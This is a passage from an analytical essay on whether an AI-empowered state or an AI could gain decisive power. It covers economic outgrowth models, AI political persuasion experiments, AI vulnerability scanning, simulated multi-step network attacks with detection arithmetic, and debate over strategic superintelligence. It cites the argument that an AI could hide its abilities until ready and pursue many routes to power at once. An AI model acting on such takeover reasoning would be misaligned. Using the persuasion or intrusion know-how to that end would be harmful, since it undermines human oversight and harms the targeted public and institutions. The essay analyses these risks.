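If the leader starts by growing 10 percent a year, the whole process takes ten years. Halfway through, its share has risen by only seven points. It passes 99 percent less than three weeks before the end, when its output doubles about every two weeks. Davidson finds it plausible that mature technology could double both mental labor and physical infrastructure that fast, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. Without growth that fast, the leader gets richer but doesn't pull far ahead of everyone else.

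By the same calculation, a country or bloc that stops trading with the rest of the world needs more than half of world output to outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. If it stopped trading while other countries traded among themselves, they would together be the larger economy and would grow faster. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

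No country makes everything it needs. Chip production alone involves essential steps in many countries, and a leader that stopped trading would have to rebuild them. Davidson answers that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third but leave the leader's share above half. With growth that fast, the leader would soon make up the loss. A credible threat to stop trading might also get the leader terms that let it avoid the loss entirely.

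He is much less sure about technological diffusion, the spread of new methods to countries that didn't invent them. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, the announcement alone made similar systems easier for others to build. A buyer can take a robot apart to learn how it works. And if American AI systems direct work in German factories, the new machines are in Germany from the start.

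One reply is that copying takes time. If the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than human engineers can reverse-engineer its products, each copied design is obsolete before a rival can manufacture it. This argument holds only if rivals lack access to good AI. They might well rent it from the leader's companies, which would be competing for their business.

Forethought argues that a bloc with more than half of world output could come to produce over 99 percent of it, but only if it accepted short-term losses, held together internally and tried hard to keep its technology from spreading. Davidson is unsure whether any government would make the effort. An American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales and would make friendly democracies poorer. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries is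 the most likely to try, and he sees the existing export controls on AI chips as a beginning.

He also considers resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that led for a while could make its lead permanent by taking the rest. This would also enlarge its share if the first to arrive could take everything, but the shares wouldn't change if each country took energy in proportion to its output.

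A single company has a harder task because it must build physical capital before rivals match its AI. If it started with $1 trillion of machines and had nine months, their value would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion and pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson originally expected early doublings to take about a year and thought the company would probably fail. He later judged its chances somewhat better, assuming that rapid gains in AI software would come first.

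### When does a lead feed itself?

In Davidson's formula, size alone drives growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, breaks the process into parts. A decisive economic advantage exists when feedback widens an early lead until the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. It falls short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it need not give the leader any power to coerce.

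The model follows gaps between a leading and a following bloc: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have to run it and, in some versions, how much other capital they own. With plentiful hardware and fast investment, the core of it is two equations:

growth of the quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

growth of the use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

Normally a and d are negative, because followers learn and catch up. At a = −0.14, half of a quality gap closes in five years if nothing else acts on it. The coefficient b measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The gaps close if a + d is negative and a × d is larger than b × c. Otherwise they widen. If a and d are both −0.2, a × d is 0.04, so the gaps widen once b × c exceeds 0.04.

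Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. If it reinvests enough, the shortage protects its lead, since the poorer follower can't keep up.

Nobody knows the values of most of these coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges in 4,000 Monte Carlo simulations, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and fast or slow investment. The shares below are the lowest and highest across those settings.

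| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gap tends to close | 20–24% |
| The gap tends to widen, but the leader is less than 100 times richer after 20 years | 16–38% |
| The leader becomes at least 100 times richer within 20 years | 39–62% |

A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. In the middle group, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average, which few people would call dominance.

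Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive value of a, meaning that better AI directly helped the leader improve its AI further, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in another 80 runs, and learning from wide use drove it in the other 2. Sytsma therefore concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary.

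That claim holds in the model but understates how much the explosion matters there. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would be expected to have a positive value. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The ranges also explain why so many runs diverge, because Sytsma drew b and c evenly from 0 to 1, and about 83 percent of such pairs have a product above 0.04. These shares therefore reflect the chosen ranges as much as the world and can't be read as probabilities.

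The upper limit for a is also doubtful. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the advantage lasts. This gives an extra growth rate of about 0.5. In the equation, though, a multiplies the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster the further ahead it is. The two ways of using 0.5 give the same growth only when the leader is already about 2.7 times ahead.

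METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on this feedback from AI to AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The estimate suggests that the feedback is already happening, but it doesn't show that a is positive, because a describes a gap between blocs, and a rival's AI may speed up the rival's research as well.

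Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace any worker, which removes much of the absorption problem. An appendix relaxes this assumption. As long as people remain important to production, each addition of AI labor contributes less, and the feedback is weaker until AI does most of the work. If catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap could also become very large but finite instead of growing forever. The model does not include alliances or wars.

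### Choices inside the economic route

The leader has to decide what technology to sell. Withholding it slows the followers but gives up income that pays for the hardware the reinvestment loop depends on. Sytsma lets the added investment in AI infrastructure range from 0.3 percent of national output to 10 percent, a wartime level of effort. If the leader were already 100 times richer than a follower and invested 10 percent, it would spend ten times the follower's annual output on hardware each year. To become that rich, it would first need years of sales to the countries it hopes to outgrow.

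The government also has to decide when to stop selling. In Davidson's simple model, a bloc that cuts off trade when it has 55 percent of world output wins, but one that does so at 45 percent loses to everyone else. Extra labor raises the share, but the government still has to judge what the share is and how much of it depends on foreign suppliers.

Rivals have reason to act long before that. Sytsma simulated followers that responded once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength package that restricted the leader's advanced chips and hardware expansion prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one. The 68 percent figure comes from 82 runs. Earlier action generally worked better, but in runs with an intelligence explosion, even the strongest package succeeded only about a quarter of the time when it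 came early. Sytsma modeled the restrictions by changing coefficients directly and did not explain how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would keep chips from the leader.

The leader would therefore prefer that its rivals not react until they can no longer do much to stop it. But an economy that builds data centers at a wartime pace and refuses to export its best products is hard to overlook. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would respond with force, although that may be their best remaining option once they expect to fall behind permanently. A leader might try to prevent this by promising to respect their sovereignty, or by sharing its gains with enough of them. Either would require the leader to give something up, and a state that will soon be too weak to enforce a promise may not believe it.

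Few of these choices require new ideas. Governments already use export controls, and Davidson doubts whether a leader could make its own companies comply with them, which depends more on authority than on insight. Timing and alliances are harder. Davidson points out that if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or credible commitments could hold such a bloc together, but its members have to believe in them. If an ally that supplies 10 percentage points of the bloc's 55 percent share changes sides, the bloc is left with 45 percent.

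## Persuasion and vulnerability scanning: how far the work divides

The economic route takes years and depends on factories, trade and allies. Two other jobs the ambitious state gives its copies, writing to foreign voters and searching software for flaws, need little besides computers and look like clear cases of embarrassingly parallel work. Researchers have measured both far better than strategy, so we can see roughly where each can no longer be split among more copies.

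### Persuading one person at a time

The unit of work in persuasion is a conversation between one copy and one person. A copy discussing housing policy with a voter doesn't need to know what other copies are telling other voters. A campaign that wants ten times as many conversations can run ten times as many copies with no loss (λ = 1), as long as it can find enough people willing to talk.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on such conversations, in which 19 AI models talked with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinion 9.4 points further than the control condition did. A version that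 combined everything that made the AI more persuasive would move it an estimated 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. One month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

Some changes to the AI raised the effect much more than others.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently after the initial stage | 3.5 |
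| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information about the voter adds only a small gain, so a copy can do nearly as well without it, which makes the work easier to divide. The result in the second row makes the advantage harder to keep, because choosing replies this way made a small open model, which anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

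The number of facts mattered most, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims were often wrong. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78 percent otherwise. But the false claims were not what made the AI persuasive, since one model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to make facts up persuaded people no better.

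Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, because many have already chosen a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned people to talk with an AI that favored one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States in 2024, the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

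### Is the advantage skill or volume?

These experiments compared AI with no persuasion, so they don't show whether AI is better than a good human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

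The AI tied with the coached debaters once Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI without those limits produced 294 words in less than a second. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from 37 to about 12.

This result favors the parallel-labor view, at least for persuading members of the public. The AI apparently won by supplying more material rather than through a rare insight into people. Its human opponents showed little sign of such insight either. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average, and the differences within each group were small. But the experiments did not include experienced negotiators or politicians, and the persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. Some persuasion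 also depends on one particular person. A diplomat who fails to win over a foreign minister can't make up for it by persuading a thousand other people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate test, the AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

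### What real campaigns achieve

Older evidence from real elections suggests a further discount. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, including nine new ones. They estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, as a best guess, zero average effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Campaigns sometimes persuaded voters months before the vote, but the effect usually faded by election day. Campaigns did better when they put unusual effort into identifying voters who were open to persuasion.

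The professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments moved opinion 6.9 points in a paid survey. If contact by human campaigners has so little effect on real votes, much of the AI's larger effect might also disappear outside the survey. The comparison is rough, because the canvassers were British fundraisers discussing policies, while the field experiments mostly concerned American candidates. Some field experiments have also found lasting changes after long conversations on particular issues. Still, the comparison is a reason not to read a 13-point change on a survey scale as 13 votes per hundred people.

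### How many conversations would change a close vote?

Suppose ten million people in a neighboring country will vote on a treaty that the ambitious state wants, and the treaty is losing by 49.5 percent to 50.5. The gap is 100,000 votes. Every voter who switches takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the state needs slightly more than 50,000 people to switch. If each conversation makes a voter switch with probability e, it needs about

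50,000 / e

conversations. The table makes the generous assumption that a shift of one point on an opinion scale means one switched vote per hundred conversations. It also assumes that everyone votes, that nobody has two conversations and that no rival responds.

| Switches per 100 conversations | Basis | Conversations needed | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9 | Effect straight after the conversation | 390,000 | 4% |
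| 5 | About 40 percent of that effect left after a month | 1 million | 10% |
| 1.9 | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 2.6 million | 26% |
| 0.1 | A hypothetical value closer to the field evidence | 50 million | 500% |

The task could be anything from easy to impossible. Even the third row is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 0.4 to 3.3. At 0.4, the state would need 12.5 million conversations, which is more than its ten million voters.

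The state would have enough copies in any of these cases. At 14 minutes each, the median length in the first of the 2026 experiments, 2.6 million conversations take about 614,000 hours, and 10,000 of the state's ten million copies could finish them in less than three days. The hard part is finding 2.6 million voters who will spend 14 minutes discussing a treaty with a machine. If one voter in a hundred agrees, the state gets 100,000 conversations and at most 12,900 switches, however many copies it runs. Voters' attention is the bottleneck, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider it perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside the laboratory.

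The sum also leaves out the opposing campaign. If the state holds a million conversations at five switches per hundred and the treaty's opponents hold 600,000 at the same rate, the net gain is 20,000 votes instead of 50,000. Both campaigns can add copies, but they compete for the same few willing voters. If they rent the same AI, its supplier may have more influence than either campaign, because it can decide which positions its models will argue for.

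Conversations stop being independent when voters compare what they were told. One copy can promise farmers higher food prices while another promises city dwellers lower ones, but once a journalist collects both messages, every later conversation is harder. Some political effects also depend on what people expect others to do, and a million private chats may not produce these effects as well as one public broadcast.

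Somebody also has to choose whom to persuade, of what, and when. In the experiments, people who disagree at the start change their views the most, but a campaign may gain more from undecided people who are certain to vote. A conversation held ten months before the vote may keep less than half as much of its effect as one held a month before, but waiting until the last month leaves little time to recover if opponents expose the campaign. The state also shouldn't hold a million conversations about a treaty if its cabinet may decide next month to ally with the neighbor's enemy. Copies could inform these choices by testing messages and estimating who is undecided, but more conversations wouldn't settle whether the treaty was the right aim.

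### Searching software for flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. The unit of work is one copy's search of one part of a program. These searches are mostly independent because the code already exists and does not change when searched. A copy that finds nothing in one file has used some computing time but left the other files unchanged.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic divided this work by asking each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, partly so that hundreds of copies would not find the same flaw. A thousand runs on one operating system, OpenBSD, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50,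 but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. More runs help in searches like this, especially when a machine can check whether a reported flaw is real.

The American defense research agency DARPA tested the whole process in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help, and the organizers planted known flaws in real software so that they could count the misses. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, as ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports. DARPA gives these as 86 and 68 percent of the 63 planted flaws, up from 37 and 25 percent a year earlier. Its first results counted 70 planted flaws, which made the shares 77 and 61 percent. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted.

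DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports low costs. The teams analyzed 54 million lines of code for $359,000, or about two-thirds of a cent per line, and the average successful task cost about $152. The total comes to roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, which is more than the cost per task because several teams searched the same code and often found the same flaws.

By 2026, AI companies were scanning on a much larger scale. OpenAI's tool scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days, and OpenAI reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program in which about 50 partner organizations used Mythos Preview on their own software. They and Anthropic found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks.

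### Where scanning stops dividing

Finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may read and use and volunteers often maintain. The count on November 2, 2026, was as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
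| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The confirmed and reported groups overlap only partly, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review. Reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they examined, so most candidates are probably real, though reviewers had examined only a sixth of them. Ten times as many copies would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of repairs, much as Amdahl's law predicts. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design repairs.

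AI could do more of the reviewing, and because reviewers rejected so few findings, this might reduce accuracy only slightly. The delay would then come from the maintainers, who have to accept a change to their software, and then from the users, who have to install it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier disputes the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic has released too few details for outsiders to judge. He also found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been repaired. Given the later count, a shortage of reviewers and maintainers is a plausible explanation, though Anthropic supplied those figures too.

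Searches also begin to overlap. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. If the code is fixed and the models are similar, extra copies should increasingly find what earlier ones already found. New code and better models replenish the supply of findable vulnerabilities.

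### A long operation is a chain

Finding a flaw is also only an early step toward controlling a rival's computers. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from developing a way to use it, and an attacker needs to do both. Even then, one flaw usually gives access to only one part of a network. What the attacker learns there determines what to try next, so much of the operation has to be done in sequence, unlike a search through code, which can be divided among many workers.

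The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this with simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

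If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 98.4 percent at each step to finish 60 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it would finish only 19 percent of the time. So in a long chain, a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing.

Better models also seem to have helped more than extra computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that a tenfold increase in computing per attempt improved performance by at most 59 percent. With computing held fixed, the average number of steps completed on the 32-step network rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026.

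Parallel attempts still help in the simulation. Three independent attempts, each with a 60 percent chance of success, would give a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Suppose that each of the 32 steps carried a 2 percent chance of being noticed. One copy would get through all of them unnoticed about half the time. Ten copies working separately on the same network would take 320 steps in total, with about a one in 600 chance that none was noticed. Once the defenders notice one step, they can close the way in for every copy, so in this case extra copies make the operation more likely to fail.

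They would still help an attacker who doesn't care which network it enters. A criminal group can try a thousand companies at once and profit from the ten with the weakest defenses. The ambitious state may need access to one particular ministry's network, and breaking into others would help it much less.

### Who finds and repairs the flaws first

The owner of a program can run the same search as an attacker. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, the attacker finds a share a of them, and the owner repairs a share d before the attacker can use them. If the two searches are independent, the attacker is left with

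1,000 × a × (1 − d)

openings. With a at 50 percent and d at 90 percent, that makes 50. If the attacker adds copies and raises a to 60 percent, it gets 60. If the owner raises d to 95 percent, the number falls to 25. The searches are unlikely to be independent, since similar models tend to find the same flaws, and that helps the owner. A duplicate is wasted effort for someone counting discoveries, but for an owner who makes repairs quickly, it is a flaw that the attacker also found and can no longer use.

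The advantage therefore depends heavily on how fast owners can repair their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another of Anthropic's models on their own code repaired more than 2,100 in three weeks. Open-source projects were much slower. By May 22, 2026, their maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though many of the reports were recent. An attacker needs only one suitable unrepaired flaw and doesn't have to wait for a volunteer's approval.

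Anthropic gave defenders a head start by giving them Mythos Preview first. In August 2026 it widened their access to the successor model and started a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The head start may be short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and as little as $1.19 with one of the downloadable ones, although that cheaper model got less far.

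Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but think attackers could have the advantage for a while. If the ambitious state had the best model and kept it secret, it could find vulnerabilities in its neighbors' systems faster than they could fix them. This head start might last half a year if rivals caught up as quickly as open models have.

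### Openings do not keep

Such a state could know of thousands of software flaws and have a million sympathetic voters, but both would start to lose value immediately. The voters' opinions drift back, and owners find and repair the flaws. If owners repair 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, only 28 percent are left after a year. Copies can divide the work of replacing these losses well, by continuously searching for new flaws and talking to voters. But using a flaw may reveal it, so the state has to decide whether reading a ministry's mail this spring is worth the risk of losing that access in the autumn.

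The state can make that decision only once it knows what it intends to do in the autumn. If the cabinet plans to move against the neighbor, access to the ministry may be most valuable on the day of the move. If it hopes for an alliance, the greatest danger may be that the neighbor discovers the intrusion, so it might be better not to use the flaw at all. The treaty campaign has the same problem, because the voters should hear from the copies shortly before the vote, and the date of the vote depends on what the cabinet offers the neighbor's government.

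## Why a few linked decisions might settle the outcome, and the case against

The date of the treaty vote is one of about five decisions that the cabinet has to fit together. The others are which ally to choose, which rival to move against first, what to promise and how much strength to show. On the strategic-insight view, getting these five right matters more than anything the ten million copies do afterwards.

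### Five decisions that have to fit together

Each choice is harder because opponents respond to it. If the state seeks an alliance with its northern neighbor, the southern one looks for protection elsewhere, so the choice of ally changes which target is weak and for how long. Some choices are also permanent. If the state offers to help one neighbor attack another, both will remember the offer even after the state withdraws it, whereas the state can cancel a software project and reassign the copies within the hour.

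*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) adapts Van den Steen's model of strategy to an organization led by an AI system. In the model, a decision adds value by suiting outside conditions and by fitting each of the other decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that each such match is worth one point. Five decisions can then score up to 5 points for suiting outside conditions and up to 20 for fitting one another, counting each pair from both sides. Five choices that are each best in isolation might score only 5, while five that fit together can score 20 even if none is the best on its own. A cabinet that gave each decision to a separate expert could therefore end up with a bad plan even if each expert answered well. If the ties between decisions were weak enough, the separate experts would do fine.

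Gans also allows that people with identical information can disagree about the right choice because they start from different beliefs about how the world works. More research may not end such a disagreement, however many copies do it.

Suppose the campaign succeeds only if all five decisions are right. A planner who gets each one right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, gets all five right with probability 0.7^5, or 17 percent. At 0.9 the figure is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Cutting the chance of error on each decision from 30 percent to 10 percent therefore makes success three and a half times as likely.

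Better execution may add much less. If the copies carry out a sound plan successfully 95 percent of the time, the weaker planner wins 16 percent of the time. Adding copies until execution never fails would raise this to 17 percent, whereas raising the chance that each decision is sound from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 56 percent. But this depends on execution already being reliable. A state with the weaker planner and so little labor that it carried out sound plans only 20 percent of the time would win about 3 percent of the time. Raising execution to 90 percent would give it 4.5 times as many wins, more than it would gain from the better planner.

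Linked decisions may well not be independent. If all five rest on the same reading of the neighbor's intentions, a planner who reads them correctly gets everything right, and the two planners win 70 and 90 percent of the time. If mistakes are instead spread across as many plans as possible, they win 0 and 50 percent of the time. Requiring all five decisions to be right is also harsh, since a state that loses one ally can sometimes find another. If any four right decisions are enough and the decisions are independent, the planners win 53 and 92 percent of the time. The planner with better judgment wins more often in every version, but nobody has checked which version real campaigns resemble.

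### More intelligence instead of more copies

Bostrom calls this kind of judgment strategizing. Most of the other superpowers on his list, as *Superintelligence 8* summarizes it, provide resources or tools. Hacking provides stolen hardware and money, economic productivity provides income, and technology research provides weapons and surveillance. A strategist decides how to use them. Since superpowers are relative to everyone else's ability, a planner who is right 90 percent of the time has a strategizing superpower only if its opponents do much worse. This definition doesn't settle whether it is possible to get that far ahead.

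Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, expect, along with their colleagues, that AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking would defeat them as reliably as a chess program defeats a human player. They think real life is harder to defend than a chessboard because it allows far more kinds of moves, and the AI could hide its abilities until it was ready. As a lower bound on such an AI's abilities, they picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people, so that each does almost two hundred years of thinking in a week. They accept that experiments would slow these scientists down, but argue that they would need fewer experiments because they would plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe.

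Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues compare the contest to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. The modern army would win even under a mediocre general because it has better technology, which comes from the speed and quality of thought. Neither headcount nor linked decisions matter much in this comparison, so it counts against the view that numbers decide the outcome but doesn't show that strategy does.

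It also depends on how quickly AI passes through the human range. In Go, programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within about a year. In chess and in writing code, AI took longer. If strategy is more like those, people will have had years to use AI of roughly human ability before they face anything much better, so they will have AI help that the human player in the chess comparison lacks.

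### Barak and Edelman on the limits of planning

That last point is central to Barak and Edelman's 2022 case against AI winning by what they call three-dimensional chess. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and marketing, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a system able to plan over years. But they deny that such a system would have much advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

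Barak and Edelman begin with weather prediction. A complex model is much more accurate than a rule of thumb for tomorrow, but its advantage is smaller for next week and eventually disappears, because small unknowns grow until they overwhelm the calculation. They think economies and politics behave in much the same way. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which a simple rule can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer, because skill helps only with the questions in between.

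If so, extra ability helps less as plans get longer. An engineer's design is finished soon enough for extra ability to improve the result. A chief executive's ten-year strategy depends on so many other people that a brilliant planner may do little better than a competent one. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will be worth more as an engineer than as a chief executive.

In the final step, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The human can act on advice that comes with a reason, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI executive might instead propose a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, which only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work in an unpredictable world, or that a company's board would follow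 them blindly. They also think that if the AI executive has valuable skills, engineers may be able to extract the useful parts and give them to the human side.

As evidence that leadership rewards intelligence less than other professions do, they cite test scores that Swedish men received from the army.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousands of kronor |
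|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

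### Do the Swedish scores show this?

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), the source of the data, instead emphasizes how strongly Swedish politics selects for ability. Ability scores rise from losing candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament, and politicians outscore even their siblings. Scores also rise among the executives in the table, from 0.4 in the smallest companies to 0.85 in the largest, the opposite of what we would expect if ability stopped mattering as decisions grew bigger.

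Three standard deviations is also the wrong benchmark if companies choose leaders for several traits at once. Suppose a company weighs ten unrelated traits equally, including intelligence, and hires someone three standard deviations above average on the total. On average, that person will be only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. This is close to the score for leaders of large companies, even though intelligence counts as much as any other trait in this example.

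Companies seem to choose this way. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) compared male Swedish chief executives with the rest of the population on cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at age 18. Executives differed from other skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent on the three traits combined. Even so, a large company often has more than a hundred employees who score higher than its chief executive on such traits, according to Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company*.

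The scores make it unlikely that only intelligence matters in leadership, though they don't show that it adds little. Adams and colleagues also found only weak links between the traits and how executives ran their companies. These findings give some support to Barak and Edelman, but they cover only the human range, and an AI system that also had a leader's other traits would be outside it.

### Four replies to the argument from unpredictability

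Barak and Edelman's main argument doesn't need the Swedish data. A better reply to it is that planners can change their plans. A captain can't know the weather three weeks ahead but can cross an ocean with a three-day forecast, renewed seven times. Barak and Edelman themselves say that the more sophisticated forecaster has a large advantage at short range. A planner who keeps revising gets that advantage each time, so a long campaign need not depend on a long-range forecast. This reply succeeds, so unpredictability is not a general protection against AI planners.

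People with AI tools can revise their plans too, but if every change needs a cabinet meeting, an AI planner with authority to act could revise its plan many times between meetings. Replanning helps least with choices that constrain later ones. The cabinet can't change allies every three days, for example, so Barak and Edelman's doubts still largely apply to the linked decisions at the center of the strategic-insight view.

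Small advantages can also add up. A side with a 52 percent chance of winning each contest gains little from that edge in a single contest. Over many independent contests, its chance of winning most of them rises to about 62 percent for 100, 89 percent for 1,000 and more than 99.9 percent for 10,000. This helps in trading, advertising or the search for software flaws, where an actor makes thousands of separate attempts. With five large decisions, the same edge gives only a 54 percent chance of getting most of them right. The reply therefore holds mainly where parallel labor was already strong.

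The first commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI system needs only one case in which superior planning gives it a significant advantage, so skeptics would have to rule out every case. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that AI could prepare many routes to power at once and needs only one to work. If 100 independent schemes each have a 2 percent chance of success, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

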